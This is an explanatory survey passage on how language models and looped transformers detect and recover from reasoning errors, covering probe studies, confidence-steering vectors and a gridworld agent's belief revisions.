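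*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that when a recurrent model called TRM solved Sudoku puzzles, later updates turned 20.9% of its correct intermediate entries into wrong ones at least once. Connecting the loops differently reduced this to 2.4%.

Recovery from a mistake can be rare. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined 85 runs in which a looped model made an error partway through a chain of steps. Some runs later reached a correct intermediate result, but none stayed correct to the end of the chain, and only one gave the right final answer.

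Some questions also involve no change of answer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that when Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared in its vectors by the second or third repetition and stayed there through all 16. In a much smaller looped model, Lam-Muir's *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026) found that a correct answer that reached first place later lost it in at most 7% of cases. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) notes that earlier studies found little evidence of reasoning in Huginn's vectors. Cui and Ye's description of a search that detects its own errors is therefore only one possible reading of their curves.

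### Mistakes and retries

Written solutions allow a cleaner test of error detection if researchers know exactly which steps are wrong. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on program-generated mathematics problems. In each problem, some quantities depend on others. To work out how many backpacks a school has, for instance, a model might first need to know how many film studios it has and how many backpacks are in each. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on.

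The training solutions contained no mistakes, but once a model had named the next quantity, a probe could detect from its vectors whether that quantity was ready to compute. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities and flagged about 60% of the first mistakes the models made. Ye and colleagues suggest that naming a quantity draws the model's attention to it, so the relevant information becomes clearer just after the model has made the mistake. The model can't then undo the mistake, because it can't delete what it has written.

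At first, whenever the probe flagged an error, a program deleted the sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have helped much more, because over a long solution even a detector with a 1% error rate misses mistakes and triggers needless retries.

Changing the training data worked far better. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into the solutions, each followed by a special token for going back and then by the correct step. With a 50% chance of a false start at every step, accuracy on the same kind of problem rose from 78% to 94–95%, for the same amount of training text. Training on false starts didn't teach the models to make more mistakes. Models trained with false starts at a 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so part of the gain may come from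 avoiding errors rather than correcting them.

Fine-tuning only a small number of added parameters did not teach a model that had seen only error-free solutions to correct its errors. Training all the parameters on a large amount of the new data did. Similarly, short fine-tuning with pause tokens gave mixed results, while training with them on billions of tokens worked. Detecting errors took much less training, since a probe needed only a small adjustment to a finished model.

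Current reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back without any outside program, but this doesn't always help them make progress. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed solutions to 2025 AIME problems. With ordinary sampling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had resumed from a step it had already rejected in 48% of its failed solutions, and a related 7-billion-parameter model had done so in 38%.

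### Confidence and turning back

In most of this backtracking, the model keeps its answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 9,000 pieces of reasoning from three 32-billion-parameter models. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of these contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. "Wait" usually introduced another check of the same answer.

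Cheng and colleagues asked whether low confidence leads a model to turn back. After each proposed answer, they added a sentence for the model to complete with its confidence from 0 to 9. They then split the cases at the median and took the difference between the average internal vectors of the two halves:

v = average(high confidence) − average(low confidence).

This vector is the confidence direction. Adding it while the model runs should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. At the end of a proposed answer, adding it reduced the probability of a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, while subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

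A second vector, the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, affected backtracking about as much as the confidence vector but hardly changed the confidence the models reported. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. So the confidence vector does more than control whether a model stops or continues.

The researchers also kept steering confidence while the models continued from an answer they had proposed partway through their reasoning. Raising confidence cut an average of 1,323 tokens and 4.2 further proposals, while lowering it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals.

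These results show that changing confidence can make a model turn back, but not that low confidence is the usual cause. Without steering, a model's reported confidence was only weakly related to whether it stopped there, with a rank correlation of 0.15 (the maximum possible with these data was 0.59). The position of the model's vectors along the confidence direction predicted stopping better in two models, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, but the correlation was zero in the third. In all three models, this position was related to the probability of a backtracking word. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, writing that they have spent long enough and will go with the answer they have. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that models naturally use the direction as strongly as steering does.

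Steering also doesn't seem to make the models better at telling which answers to drop. In one test, the researchers selected 186 wrong proposals on problems that the model could also solve, and 163 correct proposals on problems that it sometimes got wrong. They had the model continue from each proposal four times. The table combines the results for the three models.

| Confidence | Wrong proposal, correct final answer | Correct proposal, wrong final answer |
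|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Unchanged | 16.3% | 8.9% |
| Raised | 13.0% | 6.9% |

Steering the models toward lower confidence helped them recover from a few more wrong proposals, but also made them abandon a few more correct ones. Amplifying parts of the commit-abstain circuit had a similar effect. Without steering, the models recovered from only about one in six wrong proposals.

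### Ordinary updating or a signal of error

An answer's probability can fall even if nothing in the model represents an error. Suppose a model favours The Smiths over Oasis by 2 to 1 as the band that first played at the Boardwalk. It then retrieves a detail that is six times as likely if the answer is Oasis. The odds become 2 to 6, which gives Oasis a probability of 75%. The odds would shift in the same way if The Smiths were correct and the detail were misleading.

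Ideal updating of this kind has a property that researchers can test. If p_t is the probability of an answer at step t, then

E[p_{t+1} | everything available at step t] = p_t.

Ideally, nobody with the same information could predict whether an answer's probability will rise or fall. If a fall were predictable, the probability should already have been lower. Huginn's regular move away from the option closest in meaning doesn't fit this ideal, and neither does a result from another looped model, Ouro. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) takes the change from a looped model's early prediction to its final one and extends it further in the same direction. This raised Ouro's mathematics scores by five to seven points, apparently because its predictions had not moved far enough.

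A model can depart from ideal updating without an error signal. A network that uses loose associations first and specific facts later would show the same predictable shift. Evidence for a separate signal would have to come from comparing cases where the leading answer is equally probable but right in some and wrong in others.

Ye and colleagues' probe comes fairly close, since it often flagged a step that the model had just chosen. But it detects whether a quantity is ready to compute, which a model also has to track for correct steps, so the signal may not be specific to mistakes.

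In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose one of the four directions and recorded the probability of each. The most probable direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the direction the model finally took rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter.

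Because the researchers knew the best moves, they could separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each sentence, grouped these averages by similarity, and checked which groups were more common when the leading direction changed. The same groups were more common whether the change was for the better or for the worse, so the vectors reflected revision in general. But averaging over a whole sentence could hide a finer signal, and a probe trained to separate the two kinds of change might still find one.

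Okcu and colleagues found similar evidence in the model's answers to questions about the grid. They asked about six facts, such as whether there was a wall to the left, before and after 682 changes of direction. At least one answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good direction to a poor one, all six answers stayed correct. Still, adding the answers to a simple forecast made it somewhat better at predicting when the model was about to drop a good direction.

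A bare assertion in the text could also change which direction the model favoured. The researchers appended a sentence stating that the second-ranked direction was correct, without giving any evidence of a mistake. Among directions that the model didn't go on to choose, the asserted direction took the lead in every case where the probability of the eventual choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the leading direction in only 9.6% of cases.
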